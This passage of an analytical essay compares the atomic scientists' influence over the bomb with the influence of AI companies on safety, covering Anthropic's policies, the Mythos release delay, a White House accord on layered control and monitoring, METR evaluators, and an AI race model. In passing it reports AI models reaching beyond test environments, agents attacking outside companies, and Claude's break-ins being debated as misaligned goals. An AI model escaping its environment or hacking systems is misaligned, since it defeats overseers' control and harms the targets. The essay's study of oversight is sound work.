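Groves was not convinced that Germany wasn't building an atomic bomb until the Allies had captured the German scientists and their equipment in the spring of 1945. His caution is understandable, because a mistake could have led to the destruction of London. But it is almost impossible to prove that a rival isn't building a weapon in secret, so by his standard the project could keep its original justification until Germany surrendered.

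### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was working in Liverpool when the war began. He persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Germany from using one. In a passage reproduced in Miller's *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he wrote that he never imagined the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany. In August 1939 he had asked his former professor in Poland whether to work on the bomb. Rotblat recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* that the professor would not advise him but said he would refuse to work on it himself. Germany then overran Poland within weeks, and Rotblat put his scruples aside.

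Joseph Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, in January 1944. Two months later, by his account, General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally doing most of the fighting on land. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr talked to Rotblat about the arms race that might follow the war. In October, Rotblat's superior, James Chadwick, told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat decided to leave.

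Most of this account comes from Rotblat, decades later. The historian who interviewed him in 1989 was surprised that anyone at Los Alamos had known so much by October. A remembrance in The New York Review of Books connects the news to the later discovery in Strasbourg, but the British assessment of 1943 makes Rotblat's earlier date plausible. Rotblat was also worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, and his biographer discusses other possible motives.

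Security officers responded with a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was invented. Their chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so he gave his wife as the reason. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. His departure therefore could not persuade anybody, and the work continued without him. Researchers who resign from AI companies can now usually explain their reasons in public.

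In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat described why the other scientists stayed. The most common reason among those with scruples was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war against Japan and put off the debate until peace. A third group agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Hans Bethe, a senior physicist at Los Alamos, later testified that the scientists there started thinking about the moral implications only "when the bomb dropped on Japan" (quoted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

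Scientists who waited for the test, or for peace, before trying to use their influence gave up whatever bargaining power they had, because by then their labour was no longer needed. A few physicists, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, had refused to join at all (Marnham, *Shadow of the Bomb*), but the project succeeded without them too.

### Advice that did not reach the president

Szilard tried first, in the spring of 1945, when he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Byrnes refused to show it to President Truman. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton reported this to his laboratory in Chicago, and seven scientists there wrote a reply.

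*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The scientists thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control. They argued that if such control was unlikely, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because secrecy would delay the arms race and lengthen the American lead. Without an agreement, they expected the race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They guessed that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the head start. Their guess was right, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but nobody can say whether a demonstration would have led to an agreement.

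James Franck, who chaired the group, carried the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so Franck gave it to an assistant. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Compton attached a note complaining that the group had ignored the lives the bomb might save. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

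Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, formed the Interim Committee's scientific panel. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated 16 June 1945, they wrote that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and to ask how they could all cooperate. The Interim Committee had already decided in favour of using the bomb, and it kept to that decision. According to OSTI, the American energy department's information office, the committee settled for having Truman mention to the Soviets at the Potsdam conference that a new kind of weapon was coming. The panel had far better access than Franck, but there is little sign that it changed the decision either.

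Szilard then circulated a petition. In a covering letter dated 4 July, he argued that people condemned Germans for staying silent under the Nazis, and that scientists on the project would have less excuse for silence (Szilard (1945), in *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He softened the petition over several drafts. The version of 17 July, a day after the first test, had 70 signatures. In that version, he accepted that the United States might have to use the bomb if Japan refused its published peace terms (Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*).

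The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes what happened to the petition. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures, telling him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Oppenheimer himself had signed the panel's advice on the same question a month earlier. The army stopped the petition at Oak Ridge, a project site in Tennessee. Compton sent Szilard's copy through an officer to Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima.

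Better delivery of the petition might not have helped. Lilli Hornig, a Los Alamos chemist who liked the idea of a petition, thought the military had long since decided to use the bomb. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Most of the signers stopped working on weapons, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they objected to the work.

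### The campaign for civilian control

The scientists had much more influence once the public knew about the bomb. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed military officers to run atomic energy and made revealing secrets punishable by up to ten years in prison. The army had helped draft it, and Truman and Oppenheimer supported it. Scientists at the four main sites sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week, according to Garisto, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of November.

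The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions among the scientists' allies. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It created an Atomic Energy Commission with five civilian members, who took over bomb production and the stockpile.

This was real influence by the three tests set out at the start. The outcome changed, a president and an army had wanted something else, and the army lost power it wanted to keep. But the scientists had to accept harsh penalties for revealing secrets, and part of the victory was temporary. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military held nearly all the weapons, though it still needed presidential authority to use them, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* from The President and the Bomb. The law also did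 not address whether the country should keep making bombs. The scientists had also campaigned for international control but did not get it.

Politicians and voters listened to the atomic scientists because they had made the bomb. This supports the argument for joining, since people who had stayed out would have had less authority. But Congress needed advice on controlling the bomb because these scientists had built it, so their influence justifies joining only to the extent that somebody else would have built it at about the same time.

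### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's fall

After the Soviet atomic test in 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times more powerful than existing atomic bombs. None of the eight members at the meeting endorsed such an effort, although they thought a concerted one had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), six members wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced". The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it, and thought existing instruments could probably detect a rival's test.

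The six also answered the argument that the Soviets might build the weapon anyway. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from trying, and that if the Soviets used the weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. This is a better reply than hoping a rival will stop, because it explains how a country could stay safe without matching the rival's weapon. But it depended on a large stock of atomic bombs, and the same report recommended studying how to produce more material for them.

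The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the scientists were acting outside their jurisdiction, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue until there was "a satisfactory plan for international control" (the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950)). No such plan was ever reached, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York later judged that the advisers had been basically right. They lost even though they had official standing, they agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong, and this time nobody had hidden their advice in a file.

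Oppenheimer had taken care to protect his access. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he declined to contest attacks on other scientists' political reliability and told security officials which physicists might be Communists. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on his own reliability, and Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces an exchange in which he had to explain his advice against the hydrogen bomb. The commission revoked his clearance. Its reasons included his opposition to the weapon and had nothing to do with mishandling secrets, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the American government cancelled the ruling because the process had violated the commission's own regulations (Granholm, 2022, *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*).

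### Technical authority and Pugwash

The scientists had plenty of influence over technical matters. When Allied intelligence saw strange German construction on the Channel coast, Chadwick asked Rotblat whether the Germans could shell London with radioactive material. Rotblat calculated that they could not make enough of it. Officials wanted such advice because it helped them do what they already planned. Advice to stop building the weapon, or to hold it back, threatened a military advantage, and the scientists had no vote on either question. They changed policy in 1946, when the decision moved to Congress and they could take their case to the public.

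Some of the failed efforts led to lasting organisations. Franck's group became the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which warned the public about nuclear weapons. Rotblat moved into medical physics and organised a travelling exhibition on atomic energy, the Atom Train. In 1955 he signed a manifesto for nuclear disarmament issued by Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and gave Soviet and Western scientists one of their few chances to discuss these weapons together. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The Times Higher Education's *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012) calls him one of the few scientists who influenced governments on disarmament.

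Joseph Rotblat's time at Los Alamos helped him campaign for disarmament. He had learned there about early work on the hydrogen bomb, he met former colleagues from the project again at Pugwash, and his resignation gave him a moral standing that few physicists had. But he was already an expert when he arrived. Early in 1939 he had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and had seen that this might make a bomb possible. Max Born, who had refused to work on the bomb at all, also signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Inside experience strengthened the campaign, but people could join without it, and Rotblat had needed less than a year at Los Alamos to gain his.

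### How far the comparison goes

The Manhattan Project was a single programme run by a government at war. Its scientists owned no part of it, could not take their skills to a competitor, and risked prison if they told the public about it. The founders of AI companies have much more control because they decide whether to train and release a model, a kind of decision that Franck and Szilard could not influence. Their employees are in a position closer to that of the atomic scientists, though they can speak and resign far more freely.

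Founders have less power in another respect, because an AI company's chief executive can halt only that company, whereas Truman could have halted the whole American bomb programme with one order. AI companies can test each other's released models, which the physicists could not do with Germany's work, but they still have to guess whether a rival would also slow down if they did. Compton's mistake in 1942 is a good reason to check such guesses.

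The founders could also lose their control if a government came to treat frontier AI as a weapon and took charge of it. They would then be in Oppenheimer's position, with expertise that officials could use or ignore.

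## Have rivals and governments followed the safety-minded companies?

Anthropic's founders think they can make OpenAI and Google more careful by setting an example, which the atomic scientists could not hope to do with Germany's physicists. Much of the founders' case for building at the frontier depends on this. Several times since 2023, Anthropic has adopted a safety measure that other companies or governments later took up. But going first doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the later adoptions, since two companies that get the same government request or read about the same accident may act within weeks of each other without either copying the other.

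### Safety policies from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. Most of its main American rivals published similar policies within a year and a half.

| Date | Who published a policy | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Fifteen companies had just made safety promises to the White House |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Britain had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its Bletchley Park summit in November |
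| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | A second summit, in Seoul, was days away |
| February 2025 | Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, with a draft from xAI | A deadline that sixteen companies had accepted in Seoul was falling due |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind designed their safety policies much as Anthropic had. They listed dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, set a level at which each ability would become serious, and described the safeguards that would follow. The White House had not asked for policies of this kind. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) says the companies promised to test models before release, protect them against intruders and disloyal staff, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks. Anthropic therefore probably influenced the form of its rivals' policies. Governments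 probably had more influence on when the policies appeared and on whether reluctant companies such as Meta published one at all.

ARC Evals, the non-profit that later became METR, advised Anthropic on the policy and urged other companies to write their own. So an organisation with no frontier model supplied part of the idea, although it needed a frontier company to go first.

A company's published safety policy is evidence of influence only if it changes what the company does, and in 2025 OpenAI's did. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological weapons. Eight weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, treated it as highly capable in biology under its own policy, and added comparable safeguards. OpenAI had been warning since the spring that its models were approaching that level, so it may not have been responding to Anthropic's release, but Anthropic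 had introduced the type of policy it was following. In the same month xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and it published one only in August, after researchers at rival companies had complained.

### California's disclosure law

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, made part of this practice compulsory in California. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, before any other leading AI company and five days before the legislature passed it.

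Many other people wanted this law. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Newsom vetoed his stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A group of experts that Newsom appointed recommended disclosure rules in June 2025, and the advocacy group Encode AI co-sponsored the bill. A similar law might well have passed without Anthropic, but the company's endorsement made it harder for the industry to argue that nobody could build frontier AI under such rules. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version and was "not the limiting factor" in the law's strength.

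Anthropic had been less helpful with SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked for amendments that would reduce the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of them, and the company then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Musk publicly supported it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of lobbying "to kill and water down" regulation that employees of all the major AI companies had spoken up for. For SB 1047, "water down" is more accurate than "kill", since Anthropic's final letter was mildly favourable. A firm endorsement might have made it harder for Newsom to veto the bill, but he rejected the weakened version and might have rejected a stronger one too.

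New York followed California more directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's frontier AI law in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, so it may also have influenced New York's law.

### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. The models were unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that, until the general release, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them while the company built stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

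The delay changed when the public got the model, and it cost the company money. Another developer might have waited too, since any company that gave criminals such a tool would have faced lawsuits and furious officials, but it is hard to say for how long. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made real sacrifices in its safety decisions over the past year, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several of them, sometimes in ways the public can't see.

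OpenAI restricted a powerful model before Anthropic did, releasing GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, when Amodei worked there. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos gave defenders time to repair their software, but it did not keep the model's skill at cyber exploits rare for long. In October 2026, about eight months after Anthropic first had a model with that skill, it said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos.

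The American government did respond to models of this kind. In June Trump ordered officials to develop a way of reviewing frontier models, and in early August the leading companies agreed to a voluntary arrangement that lets the government review theirs. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish the arrangement, so outsiders can't see which models it covers or what thresholds it uses. Amodei had also asked in June for mandatory tests and a power to block unsafe releases, and officials took up the testing but left it voluntary.

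### Evaluators inside the building

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published four days after the essay.

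On 29 September Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
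2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The details give some idea of who influenced them. The companies also agreed to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. That promise almost certainly came from the summer's incidents, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. The third layer resembles Amodei's proposal of 17 days earlier but is weaker, because an auditor can check a company's controls without having a desk and a laptop in its offices. It also resembles the outside testing that seven companies had promised the White House in 2023. Amodei's essay may have helped revive the idea, but the idea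 was three years old and the incidents had already made it urgent.

The accord also suited Trump, who did not want new laws. It creates no legal duties, and he called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation in response to an alarming run of safety failures. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". He had wanted governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, but got a promise from his competitors instead.

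Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. It is also using the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and that the company could require them to remove some sensitive findings before publication.

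Anthropic soon used that power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. The public learns more from this than from a company's own report, but still has to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

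*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and it works in a building that some AI company employees also use. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR's access is still of some use, because ending it would publicly embarrass Anthropic. But rivals that copy the arrangement will also be able to take back their evaluators' authority, unless a government gives those evaluators legal powers.

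### The autumn of slowing down

The order of events makes it hard to credit Anthropic with starting the calls to slow down. The employees' letter in July, OpenAI's two-week halt in August and Coxon's resignation in September all came before Amodei's essay. Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace within days of the essay. Altman added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation, or for permission under competition law, before working on safety.

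Amodei may have helped bring about their agreement, but all three men had just watched AI agents attack outside companies and a young researcher's warning spread around the world. They also had an interest in sounding responsible. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set their own safety terms (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

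OpenAI's conduct was mixed. On the day of the accord, it announced products that would make AI more persistent and independent. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Delaying the money from a listing could be a real sacrifice, but less of one for a company that can raise it elsewhere.

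On 22 November OpenAI published the history of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict text they haven't seen, in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies usually keep such data secret, and outsiders can use it to judge how fast the frontier is moving. On this point OpenAI was more open than Anthropic had been in METR's report less than three weeks earlier. But publishing the data does not itself slow development, and investors can also read such figures as a sign that the company is doing well.

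On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The run will start in January instead of November, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reproduces much of a TechCrunch article. More than 100 technical employees have moved from making models stronger to working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

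Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, the six weeks lost would be nearly half of it. Smaller experiments have continued, and he expects them to recover some of the lost time but "far from all". He also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic has promised a new waiting period of only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes.

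Governments have done less than the companies about the pace of AI research, and no American law yet limits it. Amodei also asked the United States to work with China on safety, and in September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline was part of a Chinese state visit that officials must have been preparing long before his essay appeared. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, so on this question he is asking governments for less than some of his critics are.

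### Calvin's complaints and Amodei's reply

In October Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of Encode AI, asked in public what kind of company Anthropic really was. He was reacting to its defence of a leaked draft bill, and on 19 October he wrote that this defence was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the problem. Mowshowitz reproduces his nine complaints. Four concerned the company's growth, including its spending on computing power and its use of Claude to speed up AI research. The other five concerned its promises and its lobbying:

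- Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow or stop alone if it could not show that its models were safe enough.
- It was the first company to write a second, weaker safety framework, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally.
- It had told Congress that Claude's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back.
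- It had commented after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place".
- Its draft bill would have overridden much state law and set a very high bar for federal officials who wanted to block a dangerous model.

Amodei answered two days later. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them. He defended the two changes to its safety policies by saying the company needed flexibility, and said its growth was ordinary business that began before he called for a slower pace. His main reply was a list of nine things Anthropic had done in the past year at a commercial cost, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's list.

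The table applies the three tests of influence to them. The judgements are rough, especially on what would have happened anyway.

| Step | Did it change an outcome? | Would it have happened anyway? | What did it cost Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backing SB 53 and other state laws | Helped bills to pass | Quite possibly | Political goodwill, little revenue |
| Strict biological safeguards | Claude refuses more requests | In a milder form | Some sales to biologists |
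| Holding back Mythos | The public waited four months | Perhaps for a shorter time | Part of a lead of several months |
| Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Not clearly | No | Little |
| A dispute with the Department of War | Unclear, since the military has other suppliers | No | Government business and goodwill |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Unclear | Officials first imposed them in 2022 | Little, since they also hold back Chinese rivals |
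| Refusing customers under Chinese control | They lost Claude but could use other models | Probably not | Revenue |
| Detailed risk reports | Outsiders learned more | In part, since OpenAI published a system card in early 2023 | Staff time and some embarrassment |
| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | Not in how anyone builds AI | No | A great deal |

Mythos and the biological safeguards are the strongest cases because they changed what people could do with a dangerous technology and Anthropic gave something up for them. The gift of stock was probably a larger sacrifice than either, but it didn't in itself make the company's models safer.

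Amodei was answering the charge that Anthropic doesn't make sacrifices, and he has a good case. But almost nothing in his list concerns how rivals responded, which is what the race to the top is about. Where rivals do appear, they are moving the other way. Amodei says they sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. Competition for staff and competition for customers can push companies in opposite directions, since a researcher choosing a job may prefer the stricter company, while a biologist whose harmless question Claude refuses has a good reason to switch to a competitor.

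Calvin may also have had some influence. Six weeks after the exchange, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. This was partly a return to his old position, since in 2025 he had opposed an attempt to override state laws. But the draft bill had departed from that position, and Anthropic moved back after people outside the company objected loudly.

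### When weaker promises spread

Companies also learn from each other how to weaken their safety commitments. In a footnote added to its scaling policy in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, although it would then admit the risk publicly and press for regulation. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it followed its own framework might depend on what others in the field did. OpenAI added a similar exception that April, but said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed. A year after Google's revision, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if others did not, and began separating its advice to the industry from its own plans, much as Google had.

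Nobody outside the companies knows whether they copied the exception for competitors from one another. Each could have concluded separately that holding back does little good when others don't. But the same doubt applies to the spread of the original safety policies, and a defender of Anthropic who treats similar wording as a sign of influence when standards rise has to do the same when they fall. If Anthropic's example helped spread safety policies, it may also have helped spread the exception.

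The second framework that Calvin criticised could have a similar effect. Anthropic wrote it to comply with SB 53, which lets California penalise a company for breaking its published framework. A company that keeps its ambitious promises in one document and its legally enforceable ones in another can look careful with little risk of a penalty. If rivals do the same, the law will bind all of them only to their weaker documents.

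Mowshowitz argues more broadly that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead the "race to the top", gives its competitors a reason to run both races. Amodei still thinks his company's record justifies the strategy.

### What would have happened without Anthropic

Suppose that a rival had a 90 percent chance of adopting some safety measure within a year after Anthropic did so, and a 70 percent chance if Anthropic had never existed. If the rival adopts it, the chance that Anthropic's example made the difference is only

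(0.9 − 0.7) / 0.9 = 22 percent,

assuming that the example never puts anybody off. If the rival would have had just a 10 percent chance without Anthropic, the figure is 89 percent. An observer sees the same thing in both cases, which is a rival adopting a measure after Anthropic. The whole dispute is about the second number, and nobody can observe it.

That number is higher because the companies faced some of the same pressures. Rivals acted soonest after Anthropic when governments were asking every company for the same thing, as in 2023, or when accidents had frightened all of them, as in September 2026. When Anthropic acted more on its own, such as by refusing Chinese-controlled customers or giving away stock, there is little sign that anyone followed.

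If Anthropic had never existed, the pressures on rivals and governments would also have been different. Its staff might have worked at OpenAI and made it either more careful or faster. Without Mythos, officials might have taken longer to worry about computer security, or another company might have built something similar and released it at once. These possibilities suggest different conclusions about Anthropic's influence, and no one can observe what would have happened without it.

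Better records would still narrow the range of plausible answers. If Anthropic published how often and when recruits mentioned each of its practices to the companies they turned down, outsiders could check whether rivals soon changed their own versions of those practices and left others alone. Former employees of OpenAI and Google could say whether anyone mentioned Anthropic when their companies wrote their policies.

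The postponed training run may be a cleaner test than the earlier cases, because Amodei says that no incident caused it. If OpenAI or Google delays a run in the next few months without a new accident or a new law, the case for his mechanism will be much stronger. They could instead use the six weeks to try to get ahead.

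## Does another careful competitor speed up the race?

If OpenAI or Google uses Anthropic's six-week delay to get ahead, it will be acting as the best-known model of an AI race predicts. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled how much safety rival teams would give up to finish first. They wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

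### How rivals trade safety for speed

In the model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

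Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is now the leader's safety, and it would then succeed with roughly that probability. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, or *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

So the leader's safety level can be at most Δ / *e*. If the leader has a capability of 0.9, the second team has 0.7 and hostility is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If a third team then joins with a capability of 0.8, the gap halves to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 percent, even though the newcomer doesn't win.

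Adding teams makes the race closer on average, though a newcomer far ahead of everyone would widen the gap. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The table applies their formula with *μ* set to 1, which means the largest possible advantage in capability helps a team as much as dropping every precaution.

| Number of teams | Risk of disaster, hostility 0.5 | Risk of disaster, hostility 1 |
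|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 53% | 75% |
| 4 | 61% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |

Nobody knows what *μ* or *e* is for AI, so these percentages aren't forecasts, and the pattern is more useful than the exact figures. Going from two teams to three, roughly what happened when Anthropic joined OpenAI and DeepMind, adds 8 to 11 percentage points to the risk. Halving hostility lowers the risk by more than removing a team does. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, the risk is far lower, but extra teams still raise it. With *μ* at 6 and hostility at 0.5, the risk rises from 8 percent with two teams to 19 percent with five.

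The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. The teams that cut corners are then the ones that know they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With the same *μ* and hostility, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

*Racing to the Precipice* recommends encouraging teams to merge, since dividing them helps only in very specific situations. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to form a separate team, and in 2023 Amodei declined to merge the two companies.

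### Teams that want different things

The model assumes that every team has the same preferences, so in the model a company founded by people who are frightened of AI cuts corners as readily as any other. That leaves out the main reason people give for founding a careful company, so the model can't settle whether Anthropic should exist.

Armstrong and colleagues mention that hostility could differ between teams but don't analyze that case. For two teams, the inequality above still applies, with *e* as the hostility of the team in second place. If the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 when the pursuer is hostile (*e* = 1) and 0.8 when the pursuer would be fairly content to see the leader succeed (*e* = 0.25). The leader's own good intentions don't affect its safety, because the team chasing it limits how cautious it can be.

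In this model, a careful company can therefore help by being a relaxed pursuer, provided no hostile team is also close behind the leader. It can also help by getting far ahead, but a narrow lead over hostile rivals does little good. According to Amodei, leads at the American frontier are rarely more than a few months.

Companies could also try to make losing less painful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add to the model a promise that the winner will give away a share of its enormous profits. If every team promises half and considers giving money to the chosen causes only 20 percent as bad as a disaster, hostility of 1 falls to an effective 0.56, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.36. In the version they recommend, the promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, whereas Anthropic's gift of 5 percent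 of its stock doesn't bind any other company.

Knowing more about rivals can also be dangerous. In the model, the risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. That makes a recent exchange of data harder to judge. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's pretraining loss over time, as OpenAI had done in November. It responds to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If such limits follow, the teams are no longer in the race that the model describes, but otherwise each company has learned how close the other is. Kaplan points out that loss is an incomplete measure because it doesn't reflect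 the reinforcement learning after pretraining.

### An experiment with 338 players

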